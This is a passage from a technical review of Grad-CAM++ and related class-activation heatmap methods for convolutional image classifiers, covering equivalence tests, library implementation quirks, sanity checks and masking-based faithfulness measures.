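For each photograph and method, Lerma and Lucas multiplied the image, pixel by pixel, by its normalised heatmap, which darkens the regions where the heatmap has low values. They then ran the network on the result and recorded the softmax probability of the class. The relative performance of one method against another on a photograph is the ratio of these probabilities, so if the first method's is 0.6 and the second's is 0.5, the relative performance is 1.2.

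They averaged the ratios across photographs with a geometric mean, which treats the two methods symmetrically. Suppose one method leaves twice as much probability as the other on one image and half as much on another. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which would favor the first method, but reversing the comparison would favor the second by the same amount. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

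To keep the classifier's mistakes out of the comparison, they used only the 4,219 images for which it gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They computed the heatmaps once with gradients of the class score and once with gradients of the softmax probability.

| Comparison | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
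| Positive-gradient Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive-gradient Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On this measure, most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM comes from discarding negative gradients. The share is easiest to calculate from logarithms, which turn ratios into sums. With class-score gradients, Grad-CAM++ gains 0.21 in log terms over Grad-CAM, and positive-gradient Grad-CAM gains 0.15, about 70% as much. With probability gradients, the gains are 0.24 and 0.22, so the share is about 90%.

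The ratio of 1.06 still gives Chattopadhyay and colleagues some support. It comes from the class-score version, which their algorithm uses, and means that the cell coefficients raise the probability by about 6% on average, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.41 across 4,219 images, so the mean is about nine times its standard error.

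The standard deviation is also too large for the word "equivalent" in the paper's title to be taken quite literally. A difference of 0.41 in the logarithm is a factor of 1.5, so the network must have responded quite differently to the two masked images for a fair number of photographs, even though the differences largely cancelled in the average. With probability gradients, the standard deviation is only 0.11, a factor of 1.12, and the two methods are close on individual images as well.

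The cell-coefficient formula probably explains the closer match. When a network is confident, its probability barely changes in response to small changes in the scores. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p·(1 − p) times the difference between the two score gradients, and at p = 0.99 that factor is about 0.01. This makes T · g smaller and moves the coefficients even closer to 1/2. All the photographs in the comparison had probabilities above 0.5.

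Lerma and Lucas note that masked images may not be the best way to judge a heatmap, but that similar heatmaps must at least produce similar masked images. Similar probabilities on the masked images are weaker evidence that the heatmaps are similar, since a network can give the same probability after seeing two different parts of an object. They do not report how closely the heatmaps overlap across the 4,219 photographs, which would test the claim of equivalence directly. They leave tests on other datasets and networks to future work.

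### The original test without the ReLU

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had tried removing the ReLU from the gradients. They measured the average drop, which is the mean percentage fall in the network's confidence when its input is the image multiplied by its heatmap instead of the original image. A lower figure is better. They got these results on PASCAL VOC 2007, an earlier edition of the photograph collection used in the boat example:

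| Weighting | All gradients | Positive gradients only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28.54 (Grad-CAM) | not tested |
| Cell coefficients | 32.43 | 19.53 (Grad-CAM++) |

With all gradients included, the cell coefficients made the result about 4 points worse than Grad-CAM's. Adding the ReLU then improved it by about 13 points. Lerma and Lucas cite the initial drop as support for their view, since the coefficients alone did not beat the plain average. The original paper does not report a result for positive-gradient Grad-CAM, which uses a plain average of the positive gradients. Lerma and Lucas made that comparison in their own experiment, but with different photographs and a different measure. They conclude that using only positive gradients is necessary for the improvement and, in most cases, sufficient.

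The figure of 32.43 probably overstates the ReLU's value somewhat. The formula gives negative gradients larger coefficients than positive ones of the same size. If T · g is −1, the coefficient is 1, and if T · g is +1, the coefficient is 1/3, so the negative gradient gets three times the weight. Removing the ReLU therefore both includes negative gradients and exaggerates them. A plain average includes them without exaggerating them, so positive-gradient Grad-CAM might improve on Grad-CAM by less than 13 points.

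The same numbers are somewhat at odds with the claim that the coefficients hardly vary. If every coefficient were exactly 1/2, Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU would produce the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM, and its average drop would be 28.54 rather than 32.43. Either the coefficients varied enough on these photographs to change the average drop, or the experiment included the rescaling step that is in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' program but not in their formula.

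### Networks that end in pooling

Some consequences follow from the formula without any experiment. Take a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as CAM requires and as ResNet-50 does, and let v_k be the linear layer's weight for map k and the chosen class. The gradient is v_k/Z at every cell of the map, so the cell coefficient is also the same everywhere. Adding up Z equal terms gives

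w_k = ReLU( v_k ) / ( 2 + v_k · mean(A^k) )

The product of CAM's weight, v_k, and mean(A^k) is exactly what the map contributes to the class score. Grad-CAM++ therefore discards the map if v_k is negative and otherwise divides v_k by the sum of 2 and the map's contribution. Relative to v_k, a map that adds 2 to the score gets half the weight of a map that adds almost nothing.

ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. If they shared a score of 20 equally, each would contribute about 0.01, and the denominator would be almost the same for all of them. In such a network the division makes little difference, and the main change is that the maps with negative weights are lost.

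In these networks, programs that rescale the coefficients, such as tf-keras-vis and AUCMEDI (a library for classifying medical images), produce exactly the same result as Grad-CAM with positive gradients. When all Z coefficients of a map are equal, rescaling changes each to 1/Z, whatever its original value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' program also gives this result in these networks.

In VGG-16, the rescaling in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' program can have the opposite effect. If all the coefficients are close to 1/2, the map weight is close to a plain average over only the cells with positive gradients. Positive-gradient Grad-CAM instead averages over the whole map, counting the other cells as zeros. Suppose one map has 40 cells with a gradient of 0.01, another has 5 such cells, and neither has any other positive gradients. Positive-gradient Grad-CAM gives the first map eight times the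 weight of the second, while the program gives them equal weights.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' program also keeps the three footprints equally bright when the gradients are 0.01, so it still equalises them at realistic gradients, where the formula does not. Lerma and Lucas tested the formula, which they say most implementations use, and they do not discuss the rescaling. Their measurements on VGG-16 do not show whether the program is equivalent to positive-gradient Grad-CAM, and near-constant coefficients would not make it equivalent.

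### Extreme coefficients

Most coefficients lie near 1/2, but a few are very far from it. For a single image, Lerma and Lucas found values ranging from −83.78 to 42.94. Over all of ImageNetV2, the range was about −1,398,101 to 559,240. They see no theoretical reason why a cell should become so important because T · g is close to −2, where the denominator is close to zero.

The two largest values match 2²³/6 and 2²³/15 to within rounding. Numbers of this form arise when the denominator is a few rounding steps from zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so their size depends on the computer's precision and carries no information about the photographs.

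In a layer with no negative activations, these values cannot affect the paper's formula. T is then zero or positive, so T · g can be near −2 only if the gradient is negative, and the ReLU removes that cell's contribution. For every positive gradient, the denominator is at least 2 and the coefficient lies between 0 and 1/2. The instability that Lerma and Lucas found in VGG-16 therefore does not affect the heatmap.

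Layers with negative activations have no such protection. Some networks use activation functions that let small negative values through. A user can also pick the wrong layer by accident. In the VGG-16 from PyTorch's torchvision library, a convolution and its ReLU are separate layers, so the output of the "last convolutional layer" still contains negative values. T can then be negative, and T · g can be close to −2 even when the gradient g is positive. One feature map could then receive a weight thousands of times larger than the others, and the heatmap would show little except that map.

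The ReLU also protects only partly in tf-keras-vis, because the library's rescaling includes the cells with negative gradients. Suppose 49 cells of a map have gradients, 48 of them with coefficients of 0.5 and one, whose gradient is negative, with a coefficient of −83.78. The coefficients sum to −59.78, so rescaling turns each 0.5 into −0.008, and the map's positive gradients produce a negative weight. If the one cell's coefficient were 559,240 instead, the map would almost disappear from the heatmap.

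AUCMEDI rescales in the same way but computes the coefficients differently. It uses TensorFlow to differentiate the network's output three times, rather than taking powers of the gradient. When TensorFlow differentiates a grid of gradients, it sums the derivatives of all of them, so the second derivative includes the cross-derivatives that the published derivation leaves out. The coefficients therefore need not cluster around 1/2, and Lerma and Lucas's measurements cannot be applied to AUCMEDI.

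### Tiny gradients in library code

Programmers often add a small constant to a denominator to prevent division by zero. The simplified formula would rarely need one, but most programs use the original fraction, g²/(2g² + T·g³), whose numerator and denominator both approach zero when the gradient is small. MONAI adds 10⁻⁷ to this denominator, and Fernandez's TorchCAM library adds 10⁻⁸. The table gives the resulting coefficients when T·g is small enough to ignore, in which case the formula without the constant would always give 0.5.

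| Gradient | Coefficient with 10⁻⁷ added | Coefficient with 10⁻⁸ added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.498 |
| 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

In MONAI, the coefficient is half its proper value when the gradient is about 0.0002. At smaller gradients, the coefficient shrinks roughly with the square of the gradient, and the cell's contribution to the map weight shrinks with the cube.

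Gradients this small can easily occur in medical imaging, where a scan may be three-dimensional. If a network averages each feature map over 16×16×16 cells before its linear layer, two maps with linear weights of 0.1 and 0.2 have gradients of about 0.000024 and 0.000049. Positive-gradient Grad-CAM would give the second map twice the weight of the first, and the Grad-CAM++ formula would give it slightly less than twice. MONAI's program gives it nearly eight times the weight because of a constant meant only to prevent an error. The program therefore exaggerates the differences between maps that Grad-CAM++ is meant to even out.

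In TorchCAM, the constant may have no effect, for a different reason. Fernandez's code selects the cells with non-zero gradients and divides their values in place, which is meant to overwrite the old values. But in PyTorch this kind of selection makes a copy, so the division appears to change only the copy and leave the coefficients at g², without a denominator. If so, the map weight is the sum of the cubes of the positive gradients, and doubling a gradient multiplies its contribution by eight. In the paper's formula, doubling a gradient at most doubles its contribution when activations are not negative.

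Lerma and Lucas's result therefore does not apply to every function named Grad-CAM++. A user can check a particular library by comparing its heatmap with one from positive-gradient Grad-CAM, which takes only a few lines of code to implement.

### No feature map can be subtracted

Lerma and Lucas describe the intuition behind using only positive gradients, which is that negative gradients mark places with features of another class, such as a cat when the chosen class is "dog". But without negative weights, neither Grad-CAM++ nor positive-gradient Grad-CAM can darken those places as Grad-CAM does.

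A made-up example shows how this affects a heatmap. A network with global average pooling has three feature maps, which respond to dogs' faces, cats' faces and fur. The linear layer's weights for "dog" are 1, −1 and 0.5. The input photograph contains a dog and a cat, and each map has an activation of 1 wherever its pattern occurs.

| Place in the image | Active maps | Grad-CAM total | Total without negative weights | Brightness without negative weights |
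|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog's face, fur | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cat | cat's face, fur | −0.5, set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM leaves the cat dark because the evidence against "dog" outweighs the evidence from the fur. Positive-gradient Grad-CAM shows the cat at a third of full brightness, and Grad-CAM++ does almost the same if each map contributes little to the score. The faint patch is partly correct, because the cat's fur does raise the score for "dog". But the heatmap omits the stronger evidence against "dog" in the same place, so a viewer could conclude that the cat is one reason the network answered "dog".

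The effect can go further in VGG-16, because gradients vary within a map and a single positive one is enough to make the map's weight positive, as in the 2×2 case. Up to 49 cells in each map have a gradient. If each gradient were independently as likely to be positive as negative, practically every map would have a positive weight for all 1,000 classes. Signs within a real map are probably related, so some maps will have no positive gradient for a given class, but many maps that count against a class on balance will still brighten its heatmap.

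The formula thus predicts that Grad-CAM++ and positive-gradient Grad-CAM will highlight larger areas than Grad-CAM, and that each method's heatmaps for different classes of the same photograph will look more alike than Grad-CAM's. The larger areas also affect the masking comparison, in which researchers multiply the heatmap by the photograph. A heatmap that highlights more leaves more of the photograph visible, which could raise the network's confidence even if the extra area had no special importance to the classifier. Some of the advantage over Grad-CAM that Lerma and Lucas measured, 1.16 or 1.25 for positive gradients alone, may come from the larger highlighted areas.

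## The objection that one weight per feature map can mark unused parts of the image

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ compute their map weights differently, but both multiply every cell of a feature map by a single weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that this step makes Grad-CAM unreliable. A network can use the same pattern differently in different places, and a single weight cannot represent the difference. They did not test Grad-CAM++, but the argument applies to any method that gives each feature map one weight.

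### One feature map with two cells

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one feature map with two cells, and a single linear layer computes the class score from them. The activations are 4 and 1, and the linear layer's weights are −1 and +2. (The filter might respond to blue, which counts against "airliner" at the bottom of a photograph and supports it at the top.) Multiplying each activation by its weight shows that the first cell contributes −4 to the score and the second +2. Because the layer is linear, the weights are also the gradients.

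Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, which gives a map weight of 0.5. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradient. The total activation is 5, so the cell coefficient is 1/(2 + 5×2) = 1/12 and the map weight is 2/12 = 0.17. The table also includes XGrad-CAM, which *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proposed as an improvement on Grad-CAM. It weights the average by activation, which gives a map weight of (4×(−1) + 1×2)/5 = −0.4.

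| Method | Map weight | Cell with activation 4 | Cell with activation 1 | Sum | Heatmap after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contributions | – | −4 | 2 | −2 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.67, 0.17 |
| XGrad-CAM | −0.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2 | 0, 0 |
| HiResCAM | one per cell | −4 | 2 | −2 | 0, 2 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce the same normalised heatmap, with a value of 1 at the cell that lowers the score and 0.25 at the other. Multiplying a single map by any positive weight leaves its pattern unchanged, and a negative weight makes both cells dark, so better cell coefficients can't solve the problem. XGrad-CAM computes the map's total contribution correctly, but its heatmap doesn't show the cell that raised the score.

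Real layers have hundreds of feature maps, and their errors can partly cancel. If VGG-16's 512 maps differ enough from one another, some set of positive and negative weights would reproduce any pattern over the 196 cells, including the true contributions. Using one weight per map therefore doesn't necessarily make the heatmap wrong. But averaging gradients is not a way to find those weights, and Grad-CAM++ also doesn't allow negative weights.

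### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds up the feature maps:

heatmap = ReLU( Σ_k g^k ⊙ A^k )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. The method needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin prove a guarantee for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. With a weight W^k_ij for every cell of every map and a constant b, the class score of such a network is

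S = Σ_k Σ_ij W^k_ij · A^k_ij + b

The gradient at each cell is W^k_ij, so each cell of the HiResCAM heatmap, before ReLU, equals that position's contribution to the score. The cells sum to S − b. CAM has the same property, but only in networks with global average pooling.

In those networks, which include ResNet-50, HiResCAM produces the same heatmap from the last convolutional layer as Grad-CAM and CAM, so the objection to averaging does not apply to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ still produces a different heatmap because it discards the maps with negative weights.

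The guarantee does not cover VGG-16, because it has three fully connected layers. However, Fu and colleagues prove that in a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, the products of activation and gradient add up to the class score, apart from a remainder that comes from the constants in later layers. Over 1,000 images, this remainder was small on average in the last layers of VGG-16 and four other networks. The HiResCAM cells for VGG-16 therefore add up to nearly the class score. Individual cells may still be assigned the wrong share of it, since removing a strongly active cell can switch later ReLUs on or off and so change the gradients at other cells.

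Draelos and Carin also compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, so that the guarantee applied. The Grad-CAM heatmaps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof already implied.

Their survey of viewers is more informative. Five people compared the two heatmaps for each of 250 pairs of an image and a class, without knowing which method had produced which. For dogs, viewers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%. Most classes showed the same tendency, though for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Viewers also usually found Grad-CAM more focused on the labelled object, so the less faithful method often looked more convincing for these networks.

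In medical images, the difference can change a doctor's conclusion. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network had detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, as if the network had relied on the wrong organ.

### How much a single weight leaves out

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the gradients' spatial pattern can survive averaging. It arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, which treats the gradient as the same everywhere in the map.

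A less restrictive approximation lets the gradient vary over the image but makes all the maps share one pattern of variation, each scaled by its own factor. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, finds the best approximation of this kind, which accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of the squared gradients in their networks. They prove that Grad-CAM can never do better, so its averages must miss at least 65% of that sum.

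The same limit applies to Grad-CAM++. The average of a column is the single number with the smallest squared error. If the aim is to represent the gradients with one number per map, the plain average that Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out to replace is already the best choice by this measure.

The error in a heatmap can be smaller than the error in the gradients, because the squared error counts every cell, including those where a feature map is inactive and the gradient has no effect on the heatmap. Testing whether heatmaps actually mark unused parts of the image requires a network for which those parts are known.

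### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. It is a variant of VGG-16 without the fifth pooling layer, so the first fully connected layer takes the last 14×14 feature maps, of which there are 256, directly as input. The researchers set this layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of every map to zero and kept them at zero during training on ImageNet. The filters still respond to patterns in those rows, but the responses do not affect the class scores.

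The top five rows of cells depend on windows that extend well down the image, so the network can use some of the pixels below them. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence. The network still ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the centre.

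The researchers made two sets of 100 test images covering 100 kinds of animal, with one image per kind in each set. In the first set, they joined the upper part of one photograph to the bottom strip of another photograph of the same kind of animal. For the second, an image generator, DALL·E 3, drew one animal stacked on another of the same kind, and the researchers cropped the pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the unseen strip. Every test image therefore shows two similar animals, only one of which the network can use.

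To measure how much of a heatmap falls in the strip, they squared the brightness of each pixel in the strip, added up the squares and took the square root. They then divided the result by the same quantity for the whole image. A heatmap that is dark in the strip scores 0%, and a uniform heatmap scores 49%. The score is the square root of the strip's share of the total squared brightness, so a score of 28.8% means that the strip holds about 8% of that total.

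| Method | Source of the weights | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | gradient at each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | class score when only the areas where a map is active stay visible | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score when a map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | gradient averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
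| Grad-CAM++ | weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | search for the weights that most raise the masked image's score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM marked the unseen strip, including Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which do not use gradients. Grad-CAM++ marked it more than Grad-CAM did on both sets, by six or seven points. With 100 images, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, since the scores varied between images by about 8 points for Grad-CAM++ and 12 or 13 for Grad-CAM.

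The gradients in the bottom nine rows are all zero in this network, so each map's weight comes only from its top five rows. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ apply that weight to the whole map. If a feature map responds to fur and the upper animal's fur raises the score, the lower animal's fur lights up too. In Grad-CAM, maps with negative weights can darken some of the unseen rows again. Grad-CAM++ has no negative weights here, so a cell in those rows lights up whenever a map active there has a positive gradient somewhere above. This probably explains Grad-CAM++'s higher score, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test the cause.

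HiResCAM's zero follows from the zero gradients. However, HiResCAM leaves the bottom 61% of the image dark, although only 24% is unable to affect the class score. The other 37% can affect it through the windows of the upper cells. The heatmap correctly shows that the lower cells contribute nothing, but a viewer who reads the enlarged heatmap pixel by pixel would wrongly conclude that the network made no use of more than half of the image. Draelos and Carin's guarantee has the same limit, because it applies to cells, not pixels.

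The experiment shows that these methods can mark unused parts of the image, but not how often they do so in ordinary networks, where every row of cells reaches the classifier. The test images are also a hard case, because they have a second animal of the same class in the area masked from the classifier. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ for images with several objects of one class. In the masked network, it marks a second animal that has no influence on the classification, so a heatmap that covers every dog in a group is not evidence that the classifier used all of them.

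Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about Grad-CAM for a much simpler network. The network has one convolutional layer with ReLU and pooling, followed by one linear layer that receives no input from the lower half of the feature maps. All the other weights are random, as they are before training. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected brightness of a heatmap cell has a positive lower bound that grows with the number of filters and with the brightness of the image at that place. The same bound applies in the lower half.

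"Expected" here means averaged over all possible random weights. After the final ReLU no cell can be negative, so the average is positive even if many networks leave the cell dark. The theorem does not establish that any particular network's heatmap marks the unseen half, and it does not directly cover trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify analyzing random weights by citing work in which some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and they also check a trained network, the masked VGG-16.

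In this simple network, the conclusion holds for Grad-CAM++ without averaging. Activations and map weights are never negative, so an unseen cell is bright in every network where some map is active there and has a positive gradient elsewhere.

### Whether the heatmap depends on the trained classifier

A heatmap may also mark unused regions because it mostly reflects where the image contains any pattern, whatever the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and computed new heatmaps at each stage. If the heatmap stays the same when the network can no longer classify anything, it cannot explain how the network classifies. In a second test, they compared heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from a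 network trained on shuffled labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their images hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. The fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM++ images also come from guided backpropagation, so they have the same weakness. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++ itself. Passing the tests also does not guarantee that a method marks only the regions a network uses. Grad-CAM depends on the trained weights, but it still marks parts of the image that the masked VGG-16 cannot use.

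Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues later ran the test on Grad-CAM++ as part of a comparison of eight existing methods with their new method, SVD-Fusion CAM, which keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients and can combine heatmaps from several layers. For photographs, they used 1,401 images from PASCAL VOC 2012 and the EfficientNet-B0 classifier. For medical images, they used 859 brain MRI slices with tumours from the BRISC 2025 collection and the slightly larger EfficientNet-B1, which classified 97.9% of a separate test set correctly. They tuned their method on other images and computed the existing methods' heatmaps from the deepest convolutional layer. They also compared localisation and the effect of deleting or restoring pixels.

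They ran the randomisation test on 60 of the MRI slices, with five sets of random weights. The figures below are rank correlations between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, where 1 means the cells keep the same order of brightness. The researchers ignored the sign, so an exactly reversed order would also score 1. *MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) describes LayerCAM as multiplying activations by gradients cell by cell, like HiResCAM, but using only the positive gradients.

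| Method | Only the classifier head random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, several layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

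The classifier head turns the network's last features into class scores. With a random head, the network still detects the same patterns but no longer matches them to the right classes. Eigen-CAM never uses the head, so its heatmap stays the same. Grad-CAM++ does use it, yet its heatmaps kept a correlation with the originals about twice as high as Grad-CAM's. Even unrelated heatmaps would not score zero, because the researchers ignored the correlation's sign. Chance alone would give about 0.1 for 64 independent cells, the size of this network's last grid, and more if neighbouring cells have similar values.

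Comparing LayerCAM with HiResCAM suggests a reason for the high figure. Both give each cell its own weight, but LayerCAM, which discards negative gradients, scored 0.920, while HiResCAM, which keeps them, scored 0.265. Grad-CAM++ also discards them. Giving each cell its own weight evidently does not make a heatmap depend on the classifier if nothing can be subtracted.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 512 feature maps share a common pattern, active over the brain and inactive over the background, and each map also has individual differences that are about as large. With random weights of +1 and −1, the common pattern largely cancels, so in the sum it is typically only about 23 times as strong as in one map (the square root of 512). The individual differences grow by about the same factor, so neither dominates.

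If a method keeps only the maps with a weight of +1, about 256 maps add up without cancelling. The pattern they share becomes about 256 times as strong, while their individual differences become only about 16 times as strong. The heatmap therefore looks much the same whichever maps the random head gives that weight. Randomising deeper layers also changes the feature maps, which would explain why the figure for Grad-CAM++ falls to 0.355 at the next stage.

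Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not attribute the result for Grad-CAM++ to missing subtraction. Including positive-gradient Grad-CAM in the test would have shown whether the discarded gradients alone account for it. Some subtraction also remains in their networks, because the researchers took the feature maps before the activation function, where values can be negative, and a positive weight darkens a cell with a negative activation. Brain scans, with their similar outlines and dark backgrounds, resemble one another more than photographs do, so the correlations might be lower on photographs.

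Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that a heatmap should change when the network does, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. Noise lowers the similarity between two heatmaps, so a method that produced random dots would rank best. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the class's probability fell.

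They also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep part of its pattern when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact and regions with strong activations are likely to contribute most even through random weights. Suppose one group of activations is three times as strong as another of the same size, and the random weights give the stronger group a positive total. By their theorem, the weaker group then has at most about a 10% chance of matching that total.

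Binder and colleagues did not study Grad-CAM++, but by their argument, some of its correlation of 0.683 would not count against it. They recommend treating the test as pass or fail, and Grad-CAM++ would pass because its heatmaps change. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use the test with similar caution, to separate LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM from methods that clearly depend on the classifier. They place Grad-CAM++ between the two groups. But persistent activity does not explain the gap between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM. Both add up the same feature maps from the same scans, so the difference must come from their weights.

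### Two classes in one photograph

Someone who wants to know why a network answered "dog" needs a heatmap that differs from the one for "cat". A random head resembles a class the network never learned, so the randomisation result suggests that Grad-CAM++ heatmaps for different classes also tend to look alike. Photographs that contain two classes can test this more directly.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested *Grad-CAM* visualisations with people. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with exactly two labelled categories, made a visualisation for each category, and asked people which one it showed. People were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Multiplying guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM heatmap therefore added information about the class, though people were still often wrong. The result does not apply to Grad-CAM++, whose heatmaps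 lack the negative weights that help to separate classes.

Fu and colleagues compared XGrad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ and name the ability to discriminate between classes as an advantage of XGrad-CAM. One reason to expect this is their requirement that a feature map's total in the heatmap, before ReLU, should equal the change in the class score when that map is removed. XGrad-CAM approximately meets this requirement in the last layers of the networks they examined. Grad-CAM++ cannot meet it for a map that counts against the class. For example, removing a map of cat features might raise the score for "dog", but that map's total in the Grad-CAM++ heatmap for "dog" is zero or more.

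The advantage depends on the type of network. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' study, XGrad-CAM located brain tumours worse than a uniform heatmap would have. They attribute this to the negative activations in EfficientNet, which can bring the formula's denominator, the total activation, close to zero.

Kaczmarek and colleagues warn against judging heatmaps by whether they mark the right object, because a classifier may rely on something else. Covering the cat in a photograph of a dog and a cat would show whether the classifier used the cat as evidence for "dog". If the score for "dog" stays the same or rises, the cat was not evidence for it, and a "dog" heatmap that marks the cat is misleading.

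## Whether Grad-CAM++ maps keep the evidence the classifier needs

Covering part of a photograph and running the classifier again shows whether that part mattered. Chattopadhyay and colleagues based their test of faithfulness on this idea. If a heatmap marks the evidence a network needs, the network's confidence should stay high when most of the rest of the image is covered.

### The masking test

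As in Lerma and Lucas's later comparison, the network classifies each photograph again after multiplication by its heatmap. Let Y_i be its confidence in the predicted class for photograph i, and O_i its confidence in the same class for the masked version. Over N photographs, the three measures are

average drop = (100/N) · Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

increase in confidence = (100/N) · (number of photographs with O_i > Y_i)

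win rate = (100/N) · (number of photographs where Grad-CAM++ has the smaller drop)

The original formula for average drop leaves out the division by N, which Pham (2023) includes in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*.

Suppose the network's confidence in "dog" is 0.8 for the full photograph, 0.4 after masking with Grad-CAM++ and 0.2 after masking with Grad-CAM. Confidence drops by 50% with Grad-CAM++ and by 75% with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM++ does better. On a second photograph, masking with Grad-CAM++ raises the confidence from 0.6 to 0.7, which counts as a drop of zero. Over the two photographs, Grad-CAM++ has an average drop of 25% and an increase in confidence of 50%, because confidence rose on one photograph out of two.

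Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16, the older and shallower AlexNet, ResNet-50, and C3D, a network that recognises sports in video. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Images | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ | Win rate, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 82.86 | 62.75 | 3.16 | 8.24 | 86.56 |
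| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 | 70.72 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 30.36 | 28.90 | 22.11 | 22.16 | 60.51 |
| AlexNet | VOC 2007 | 45.82 | 29.16 | 14.38 | 19.76 | 72.79 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 28.54 | 19.53 | 21.43 | 18.96 | 61.47 |
| ResNet-50 | VOC 2007 | 20.86 | 16.19 | 21.99 | 19.52 | 58.61 |
| C3D | 3,000 videos | 95.26 | 59.79 | 0.84 | 6.68 | 94.09 |

Grad-CAM++ has the lower average drop in every row, but on ImageNet its lead shrinks from 20 points with AlexNet to 10 with VGG-16 and 1.5 with ResNet-50. Its win rate with ResNet-50 is still 60.51%, because a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

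On VOC 2007, masking images with Grad-CAM's heatmaps raised the network's confidence more often than masking with Grad-CAM++'s, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect masking to raise confidence when an object's surroundings distract the network. Grad-CAM's tighter heatmaps may remove such distractions more often, while also removing more of what the network needs.

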